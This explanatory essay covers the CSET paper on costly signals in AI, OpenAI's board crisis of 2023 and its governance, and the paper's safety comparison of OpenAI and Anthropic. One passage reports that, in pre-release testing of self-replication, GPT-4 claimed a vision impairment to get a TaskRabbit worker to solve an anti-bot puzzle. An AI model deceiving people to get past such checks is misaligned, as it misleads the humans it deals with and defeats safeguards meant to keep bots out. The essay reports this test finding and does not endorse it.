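# The CSET paper on costly signals and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

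## How did a Washington policy researcher come to sit on OpenAI's board?

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. *Decoding Intentions* examined how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable, and in one part compared OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Toner was also one of six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a fellow director, objected, and a dispute over her seat followed. According to Toner, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board while those directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board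 member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). On 17 November Toner and three colleagues dismissed him, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Almost the entire staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was chief executive again, with a mostly new board. Toner resigned at the end of the month. In her resignation thread, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman had concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that she and her colleagues had not wanted to slow its work.

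### A think tank with one main funder

CSET owes its existence to a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose founders include Holden Karnofsky and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown to launch the centre inside its Walsh School of Foreign Service. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, later described CSET as "incubated" by that support. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. An article on CSET's website put the third grant at $42 million and the centre's total funding at over $100 million. With either figure for the third grant, Open Philanthropy's three grants account for the full $100 million. CSET later received smaller sums from elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for a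 CSET project on AI and cybersecurity.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about the long-run dangers of AI, gave its reasons for funding a national security think tank in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its public write-up of the first grant. The foundation expected governments to act on AI increasingly often, through large funding decisions or regulation, and thought the outcome would depend on how well informed the officials were. It also held that national security and foreign policy officials tended to confuse technological superiority with security. A country can be ahead and still suffer an accident, or stumble into an arms race in which each side fears that the other will strike first, and the foundation thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make both more likely. So it wanted advisers those officials would listen to,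 such as Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had been head of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

CSET's subject matter followed from its audience. The centre planned to brief government, the press and other interested parties. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) also listed international policymakers and academics among the intended readers, and described the planned analysis as nonpartisan. One of CSET's first goals was to assess technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", which in 2019 mainly meant China. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, and Toner came to CSET from a research stay in Beijing.

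CSET's founding plan did not make it a watchdog over AI companies. One risk Open Philanthropy listed for its grant was that the centre might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation, but it judged that CSET shared its caution.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, which it filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), rules out private gain and commits it to AI technology that benefits the public. The founders later decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which a nonprofit could not raise by selling shares.

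They set up a company under the charity, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Everyone who invested or took equity signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its mission, safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity, came before their financial interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

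The nonprofit could control the company without owning most of it. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), it was the sole owner of OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity that had the power to run the capped-profit partnership as its general partner. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49 percent. The nonprofit's board therefore governed every layer, even though the three legal scholars inferred from tax filings that the nonprofit's own financial interest was 50 percent or less. The subsidiary's agreement warned investors that "it would be wise to view" their money "in the spirit of a donation".

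WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* noted that Microsoft had committed $13 billion on these terms and had no seat on the board. When the directors dismissed Altman, an investor told Fortune (2023) that investors had not been kept informed. The directors had no legal reason to consult them. They owed their fiduciary duty, the duty to act with care and loyalty, to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues argued that directors who doubted whether Altman was serving that purpose were doing their job by raising the question, whether or not they were right about him.

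The rules for removing a director were loose. Under the bylaws that took effect in January 2016, the directors were also the nonprofit's only "members", roughly like shareholders in an ordinary company. Members could remove any director "with or without cause", and they did not have to hold a meeting or give notice. They only needed signatures on a written consent from as many members as it would take to carry a vote with everyone present, which was four on a board of six.

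Dismissing a chief executive was a little harder, at least on paper. This was a decision for the same people acting as a board, and as a board they needed either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or the written agreement of all of them. But the protection was thin. Four directors out of six could first sign the other two off the board, at which point the four were the whole board and could agree in writing to dismiss anyone they liked. (This is a reading of the 2016 text. OpenAI evidently amended some of it later, because the bylaws allow at most seven directors and by 2019 there were eight.)

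OpenAI has since replaced this structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and the business became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission. The foundation holds 26 percent of the corporation as ordinary equity and still appoints its directors.

### Nine directors become six

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; and Toner.

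Hoffman left in March. Malay Mail (2023) reported that he said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, because his investment firm, Greylock, was funding start-ups that paid for OpenAI's tools. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building technology similar to OpenAI's. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to go and had been adamant about it, and that Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection. Both accounts can be true, because a real conflict of interest can also be a convenient reason to want someone gone. If Semafor's sources were right, Altman had pressed a director to leave over an outside commitment about seven months before the CSET paper appeared.

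Zilis and Hurd left the same year, and nobody had replaced any of the three by November. That left a board of six, with three votes held by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever and three by the independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

When Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left, the outside directors lost their majority, which complicates the common view that the departures made Altman's removal possible. On the board of nine, outsiders held six votes and needed five, so they could have removed a chief executive without the votes of his colleagues. On the board of six, they held three and needed four, so one of the three employees had to join them, as Sutskever did. The more important change was in which outsiders remained. If the other three had stayed, the four directors who voted against Altman would have needed a fifth vote from one of them. Semafor thought Hoffman might have had the stature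 to stop the removal, but how any of the three would have voted is a guess. Altman seems to have seen that a small board was a problem for him, since several of Semafor's sources said he had been trying to add directors in the months before his removal.

### From grantmaking to the boardroom

Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and studied chemical engineering there. As a student she came across effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. After graduating she worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and then for Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as a senior research analyst. One grant she recommended, in August 2017, gave $260,000 to support a manuscript on the risks of advanced technologies by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy later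 justified its funding of CSET with an argument about superiority and security from Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*, which is very probably the same work.

In 2018 Helen Toner spent nine months in Beijing, learning Chinese and studying the country's AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. In January 2019 she joined CSET's founding team as director of strategy. While working at CSET, she earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, and by 2022 she was also responsible for CSET's foundational research grants. According to her OECD biography, she has testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

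Karnofsky had co-founded the foundation that used to employ Toner and now funded the think tank where she worked. He had a seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2019, and in 2021 he invited her to take his place. This connection explains how her name came up, but it does not show that she was a poor choice. OpenAI was looking for people with her background. When it appointed Hurd that May, it said its mission required "expertise in public policy as well as technology" (OpenAI 2021).

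OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. The company cited her knowledge of AI policy and global AI strategy, and presented the choice as part of its commitment to deploying the technology safely. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". Altman said she brought "an understanding of the global AI landscape with an emphasis on safety", which he called critical for the company's efforts. The announcement also mentioned a CSET paper she had co-written on the need for better ways to test AI models and for sharing information about accidents.

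OpenAI knew that Helen Toner published on AI safety for a living when it appointed her, and it advertised the fact. She kept her job at CSET, and the announcement set no conditions on what she could write there about OpenAI or its competitors.

One of those competitors, Anthropic, was only a few months old. Former OpenAI employees had founded it early in 2021, with Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president. They presented it as a company for research on AI safety, and by 2023 it was selling a chatbot, Claude, that competed directly with ChatGPT. Any public comparison of the two companies on safety was therefore also a comparison between OpenAI and people who had left it. Toner had been an OpenAI director for just over two years when she and her co-authors published such a comparison.

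## What is a costly signal, and how did the CSET paper use the idea?

A costly signal is a statement or action that is informative because it exposes the sender to a loss, which a sender who did not mean it would be less willing to accept. The idea comes from economics and the study of international relations. *Decoding Intentions* used it in three case studies, two about governments and one comparing OpenAI and Anthropic.

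### Why words alone fail

Suppose an AI company announces that it will not release any model before testing it properly. If regulators and customers reward such announcements, a company that doesn't mean it will say the same thing as one that does, because it loses nothing by saying it. Listeners therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the company is sincere. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

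Cheap talk works well enough between people who want the same thing. Two friends can agree on a restaurant by talking, because neither gains from lying about which one they will go to. Rival states and competing companies often gain from lying, and each knows this about the other.

A price can help if it falls more heavily on the dishonest sender. Let B be what a sender gains from being believed, and assume for now that B is the same for everyone. A signal then separates the two types when

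cost to the sincere sender < B < cost to the insincere sender.

Suppose a company can delay a product to run more safety tests, and that being believed when it says it cares about safety is worth 10 (all numbers here are invented). The delay costs a sincere company 6, because it wanted the test results anyway and they offset part of the lost revenue. It costs an insincere company 14, because it has no use for the results and cares mostly about reaching the market first. The sincere company gains 4 by delaying, while the insincere one would lose 4 and so releases on time. Anyone who sees a delay can therefore infer that the company is sincere.

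Now lower the insincere company's cost from 14 to 8, perhaps because its engineers were behind schedule and it had little to release. It now gains 2 by delaying, so it delays as well. Observers see both kinds of company doing the same thing and are left with whatever opinion they held before. (They may respond by giving less credit for delays, in which case some insincere companies will stop bothering and a delay will again be weak evidence. It will not be proof.)

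A high cost is not enough to make a delay informative, because if the cost is the same for every company, either all of them delay or none do. Observers also need a fair idea of what a delay costs each kind of company, and outsiders rarely know that or whether the product was ready.

### From job applicants to armies

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, did much of the early thinking about costly signals. He observed that the ability to constrain an adversary may depend on the ability to bind oneself. For example, if an army burns the bridge behind it and the enemy sees this, the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. Schelling also thought that strategists underrated civil defence as a signal, because a government that prepares its people for war shows that it might fight one.

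Michael Spence gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, an employer cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education to level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else.

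A less productive applicant ends up with 1 without the education and 2 − y\* with it, so they skip it if y\* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y\*/2 with the education, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful for the job. As in the delay example, the benefit of being believed must lie between the two groups' costs. Here that benefit is 1, the difference between the two wages.

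Spence's model also shows that honest signalling can be wasteful. The threshold can be higher than it needs to be to separate the two groups. At a threshold of 1.9, the more productive applicants keep only 1.05 after paying for their education, whereas everyone would earn 1.5 if the two groups were the same size and nobody signalled.

Spence was writing about applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Governments deal with one another for decades, so breaking a promise damages their reputation. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated two ways a leader could use costs to be believed. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for abandoning, which costs nothing if the leader keeps to it. Or a leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, and bear those costs whatever happens next.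 Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, described this as the difference between commitment and signalling. Tying hands changes what the sender will later want to do, while sinking costs only reveals what the sender already wants.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

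The no-bluffing result is fragile. Branislav Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens but also improves the odds of winning a war. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again. Fearon himself called it a puzzle that real leaders do not always behave as his model predicts. The historical record also offers little support for the theory of tying hands. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that fear of a domestic audience had been crucial in any of them.

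### Quek's four mechanisms

Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. A sender incurs sunk costs at the start and cannot recover them, while a sender who ties hands incurs a cost later, and only for breaking the commitment. Quek named the two remaining combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

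His example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing it commits the sender to years of further costs. His example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters. A government pays for them now, and they reduce its losses if it goes to war. This makes its threat to fight more believable, even though the shelters do not improve its chances of winning.

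Most signals mix these types. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and warned of months of sacrifice, which made the blockade partly an installment cost. He also moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo, a reducible cost. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and soon afterward he wrote to propose a settlement.

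Quek then tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Average rating at a cost of 0 / 2 / 10 |
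|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, following through recovers them | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a broken commitment costs anything | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |

For three of the four types, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both steps, from no cost to a small one and from a small one to a high one. Installment costs did worst, as even a high cost was not reliably more convincing than a free threat. Quek suggested that people discount future costs.

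The ranking deserves some caution. At a cost of zero, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording therefore made more difference than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs had the lowest rating at zero but matched tying hands at the highest cost. An earlier experiment by Quek is a bigger problem for the theory. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

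### The four types applied to AI

The CSET paper adopted these four types and looked for examples of each in AI. It defined costly signals more narrowly than its list implies, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down or failing to deliver. This definition fits tying hands well, but not sunk or installment costs, which senders bear whether or not they keep their word.

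The CSET paper's examples of tying hands were unilateral policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test and evaluate models. These work only if someone can notice a breach and punish it. A promise to "test" a model without specifying the tests or what result would stop a release is hard to break publicly, so making it carries little risk.

The examples of sunk costs were licensing and registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. What licensing signals depends on who the sender is. If the law requires every developer to hold a licence, careful and careless developers will both have one, so a licence is no evidence that a developer is careful. But the government that imposed the rule may have revealed something by accepting a burden on its own industry. Testing facilities have a different weakness, because a government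 with no interest in safety might build the same ones to test how well its weapons perform.

The CSET paper listed sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use AI chips as installment costs. These costs recur because someone has to keep records and admit inspectors year after year. Quek had warned that a sender may stop bearing such costs, and that a promise to continue may need to be backed by a penalty. A chip-accounting scheme is therefore more believable if leaving it would break a treaty than if a minister can cancel it quietly.

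The CSET paper's examples of reducible costs were investments in more interpretable models (models whose workings people can follow), participation in developing AI investment standards, and alternative design principles. A developer might spend money on interpretability now and earn it back from customers, such as hospitals, that need to understand a model's output. But in Quek's scheme, the sender recovers the cost by following through on the promise. If interpretability pays for itself whatever the developer does about safety, investing in it is weak evidence of the developer's intentions.

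The same AI policy can therefore fit a different one of the four labels, or stop being a signal at all, depending on who adopts it and what they are promising. The CSET paper acknowledged part of this problem, noting that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

### Military AI and "democratic AI"

The first government case study covered how major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons. The CSET paper warned that a state might misjudge a rival's actions and escalate a crisis that neither side wanted. It mentioned the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but noted that many more actors now send signals and that there are more ways to misread them.

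A government that wants to show it is holding back a weapon may have to reveal that it has one, and the details may help an adversary. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* listed this tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs that policymakers have to manage. It advised them to consider whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argued that autonomous weapons may also make signals harder to interpret. It cited research suggesting that security experts forgive a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, more readily than the same error by an AI-directed system. It also raised the possibility that states could threaten automatic retaliation against anyone who enters their airspace. That would be an extreme way to tie one's hands. Because no one could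 call off the retaliation, the threat would be believable, but it would also be dangerous if a pilot had merely strayed off course.

The second case study concerned "democratic AI", meaning AI whose design, development and use embed commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. When the American government promotes such commitments abroad, critics can hold it to the same standard at home. The CSET paper warned that the United States could face charges of hypocrisy and could fall out with partners that did not share these principles.

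"Decoding Intentions" called signals like this inadvertently costly. The government may have meant to reassure one audience and discovered only later that it had offended another. An unplanned cost can still inform observers, but only if they can see that the government knew about it and carried on. If they think the government failed to foresee the reaction, they learn more about its competence than its values.

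The CSET paper also discussed multivalent signalling, its term for sending more than one signal. Matching messages from governments and companies can make a commitment more believable, but a government's promise of restraint can lose its credibility if the country's leading companies advertise how fast they are moving. Foreign officials may also misread a signal if they do not know enough about the technology behind it.

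The CSET paper's main practical advice was that policymakers should build costly signals into tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. It also recommended including allies and competitor nations in the exercises, and holding focused dialogues to clear up mistaken assumptions. This follows from the theory, because a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if the receiver understands what the sender stands to lose. It is better to discover a misunderstanding about that in an exercise than in a crisis. The weakness is that a government risks little by how it behaves in an exercise, so a rival has every reason to play the part it would like others to believe.

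The paper's other, more general advice was to make signals part of a wider strategy and to keep public and private messages consistent where possible. Owen Daniels, one of the three co-authors, soon applied the framework to a current policy. According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), he published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2023 on President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals in AI policy.

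### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Fearon and Quek were mainly interested in threats, where the sender wants to look ready to fight. Much of AI policy calls for the opposite kind of signal, from a government or company that wants to look careful or peaceful. A few months before *Decoding Intentions*, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also proposed a use for such signals. It described safe development as a collective action problem. Even a well-meaning company may be unable to maintain good practices if its rivals skip them, but believable signs of cooperation could let several companies be careful together. Miles Brundage made a similar case for companies and militaries in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Without such signals, he expected more of them to cut corners on safety for fear that others would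 take advantage of them.

Theory built for threats may not apply to reassurance, though. Brandon Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argued that reassurance is systematically harder. Many threats cost a resolute state nothing because it does not intend to back down, but reassurance usually costs even an honest sender something. A peaceful state that gives up weapons is less safe if its neighbour turns out to be hostile, so it may well keep them. A hostile state can then keep its own weapons without revealing its hostility, because peaceful states do the same. The same thing happens in the delay example if the sincere company's cost rises from 6 to 11. Neither company delays, so observers cannot tell which one would have been careful.

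Yoder identified two further problems. A rising state may cooperate because it is still weak, so its good conduct today is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. A state can also cooperate on matters of little importance to the other side and present this as general goodwill. He concluded only that reassurance faced obstacles that threats did not, not that it was impossible.

The most demanding application of costly signals to AI so far is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest imagined that the United States was about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. They were not certain this was possible, but fear of it could lead a rival to attack first. They asked whether the United States could convince such a rival that it would not use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival, and they went through the same four types of cost that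 the CSET paper had borrowed from Quek.

Sunk costs failed their test because an aggressive United States would gain more from being believed than a restrained one would. Other countries would leave it alone until it was strong enough to dominate them, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained United States would accept. The delay example assumed instead that being believed was worth 10 to both companies. If it is worth 20 to the insincere company, a cost of 14 no longer deters it, even though the sincere company's cost is only 6. Installment costs failed for the same reason, since the sender bears them whether or not it later breaks its word.

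Tying hands increases the penalty for betrayal, but perhaps not enough to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a country that had become much more powerful than them might not care.

Patell and Guest thought reducible costs more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow, recover them by keeping its promise, and lose them by breaking it. The penalty would not depend on anyone's outrage. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and escrow on this scale is largely untried. Governments also change, so a rival that fully trusted the current administration might still worry about the next one.

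They also considered going beyond costly signals by making the forbidden action impossible. The United States could try to build AI systems that lacked the dangerous capabilities or reliably refused to use them. A rival would then have to verify this for every system it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones.

Patell and Guest's argument is theoretical, and their pessimism depends on how much the United States could gain from domination. They accepted that weaker assurances, used together, might be enough if rivals were unsure whether domination was possible or whether the United States wanted it. A company gains far less by breaking a more ordinary promise, such as a promise to test a model before release, and regulators and customers can still punish it afterwards. Tying hands is more likely to work for such a promise if it is specific enough for outsiders to tell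 when the company has broken it.

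## What did the paper say about OpenAI and Anthropic, and has the comparison held up?

The third case study in the CSET paper concerned companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave two examples of companies going beyond public statements about safety. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks when it launched the model, and Anthropic had kept its chatbot, Claude, off the market for months. They judged that OpenAI's effort had largely failed as a signal and that Anthropic's had worked. Their account of OpenAI has held up fairly well, but their account of Anthropic relied on a decision that hardly anyone could observe at the time, and Anthropic has since dropped a similar formal pledge.

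The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic was easy to miss because it appears only in the full paper. Neither the executive summary nor CSET's one-page version names either company or mentions Toner's seat on OpenAI's board.

### The GPT-4 system card and the chatbot that came before it

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* on 14 March 2023, the day it launched GPT-4. The card compared answers from an early version with those from the launched version, so readers could see how the model behaved before OpenAI trained it to refuse. More than 50 outside experts had looked for weaknesses in the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The model could not, but in one exercise it claimed to have a vision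 impairment to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

A company that publishes material like this spends time and money on testing, sees journalists repeat the worst examples, and shows competitors what went wrong. The card can therefore fairly be called a costly signal, but it is less clear which type. *Decoding Intentions* lists releasing information about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities as a way of tying hands in its summary table, which the blogger akito-fujita (2023) reposted after the board crisis. The card fits that category only loosely, because reporting on past tests doesn't commit a company to anything about its next model. The months of testing were a sunk cost. If the card tied OpenAI's hands at all, it did so by putting the dangers on record, so that the company could not later claim to have been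 unaware of them.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had received its system card well, but that the card had done less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety. They blamed the company's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the card.

OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, a less advanced model that other OpenAI customers were already using, and this was "presumably" why the company had not tested it in the same detail or published as much. "Presumably" is an odd word to find in a paper co-written by Toner, an OpenAI director. It suggests either that the paper relied on public information and left out anything she had learned in the boardroom, or that she had not learned the reason there.

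ChatGPT's success then alarmed OpenAI's competitors. The authors described companies speeding up their internal safety and ethics reviews or finding ways around them, such as Google, which created a "green lane" to release products faster. They thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI and others had said they wanted to avoid. They also listed complaints about ChatGPT and GPT-4, including copyright, the working conditions of data labellers, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

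Some press coverage made the paper's account of OpenAI sound harsher than it was. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* described it as an accusation that OpenAI had deliberately fuelled the hype. The paper said nearly the opposite, that OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to get little attention. It concluded that a deliberate signal can lose its force because of something the sender never intended as a signal.

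OpenAI had already conceded part of the point. In the GPT-4 system card, it named racing between developers as a particular concern, because racing could lower safety standards and leave less time to prepare. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters, who predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and it said recent experience had shown the limits of quiet launches, especially when a product gives people easy access to a new capability. This was almost certainly a reference to ChatGPT.

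It is harder to say how much of the rush ChatGPT caused. Google and others also had language models, and somebody would probably have released a good chatbot before long. That affects how much blame OpenAI deserves, but it matters less for the paper's argument, which was about how the card looked to people who had just watched the previous four months.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

According to the authors, Anthropic had a chatbot but chose not to turn it into a product, to avoid adding to the hype. It released Claude only after another company had released something similarly capable. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic showed "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They believed Anthropic wanted to promote better norms in the industry rather than win the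 money back later through a larger market share.

Anthropic had told much the same story about itself. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic launched Claude six days later, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4.

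By their own accounts, both companies held back a strong model for a similar length of time, about eight months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and between nine months and a year for Anthropic's Claude. Both cited concern about racing as a reason. The difference is that OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was holding back GPT-4. The paper's contrast is fair if it refers to that release, but misleading if readers take it to mean that only one company was willing to delay a model.

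### Was it an installment cost?

In Quek's example of an installment cost, a government commits itself to future spending by maintaining a foreign base. Anthropic had made no similar commitment to keep delaying Claude. It could have released Claude at any time in 2022, and it did release it within four months of ChatGPT's release.

The lost revenue did build up month by month, which may be why the authors chose the label. But by the time the public heard about the delay, in March 2023, Anthropic had already lost all of that revenue and could not recover it. For anyone interpreting the delay, it was therefore a sunk cost. The authors' wording in this passage, fixed costs that "cannot be offset over time", would cover both types.

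The label matters because only an installment cost offers any assurance about the future. Someone who accepted the paper's label might have expected Anthropic to keep giving up revenue for safety, but nothing obliged it to. The CSET paper's table has a better example of an installment cost for companies, a commitment to monitor AI incidents in real time and follow common standards for collecting data on them.

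The delay also fits poorly with the paper's own definition of a costly signal, because Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait and so had no commitment to back down from.

### Could anyone see it?

After Anthropic published research in April 2022 on a chatbot it had trained to be helpful and harmless, specialists knew it had a working assistant but no product. They could not tell why, because a start-up little more than a year old might have lacked the staff or computing power to serve the public, or might have seen no market.

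*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* treats individual workers, universities and think tanks, as well as companies and governments, as part of the system through which such signals travel. On that view, the delay may have been a signal to Anthropic's staff, its investors and the people it hoped to hire, who could have heard the reasons in private. But the CSET authors credited Anthropic with promoting norms across the industry, which it could do only if the rest of the industry knew too.

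Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Claude helped start the kind of race that Anthropic was holding it back to avoid. OpenAI seems to have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was about to launch, since outsiders cannot tell a company that plans to launch from one that has decided to wait. A public promise not to launch first might have reassured OpenAI.

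The secrecy does count in Anthropic's favour in one way. The insincere company in the earlier delay example waits only so that others will believe it, so it launches when nobody is watching. A company that waits unobserved probably has some other reason, which may be concern about safety.

Holding Claude back counts as a costly signal only if the story is true and Anthropic did not expect to tell it later. Anthropic told the public about a week before Claude went on sale, when it had nothing to lose by doing so. A company whose chatbot had not been ready could have said the same. Dario Amodei has since repeated the account in more detail. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had an early Claude in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time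 to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". His reasons match the ones Anthropic gave in March 2023, which is mildly reassuring, but both accounts come from the company itself.

His remark about the expense also benefits from hindsight. What makes a signal informative is the cost the sender expected when it decided, and in mid-2022 hardly anyone knew that a chatbot could become one of the most popular products in the world. OpenAI evidently didn't, since it called its own a research preview. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a one in twenty chance of a hit worth 100, and that otherwise an early launch would be worth 2 (these numbers are invented). The expected cost of waiting was then

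0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9.

A company with no interest in safety would accept an expected loss of 6.9 to gain a reputation worth 10, though someone looking back from 2023 sees a loss of 100 and is impressed. However, Amodei says he feared an arms race, and if so he must have expected the public to notice Claude. The more seriously one takes this stated fear, the larger the loss he must have expected.

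The authors judged OpenAI's system card alongside everything else the company had done that year. Anthropic's signal would also have looked more muddled if judged the same way. In April 2023, six months before the CSET paper, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* described a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Raising money on the prospect of winning a race is unusual for a company that wants to slow it, though Anthropic could reply that it needed to be near the front to study the most dangerous systems.

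### System cards after GPT-4

The GPT-4 system card stood out partly because such detailed cards were still unusual. Anthropic now publishes system cards too. As the practice spreads, readers can infer less about a company from its card, because careless developers can publish one too, and more from the absence of one.

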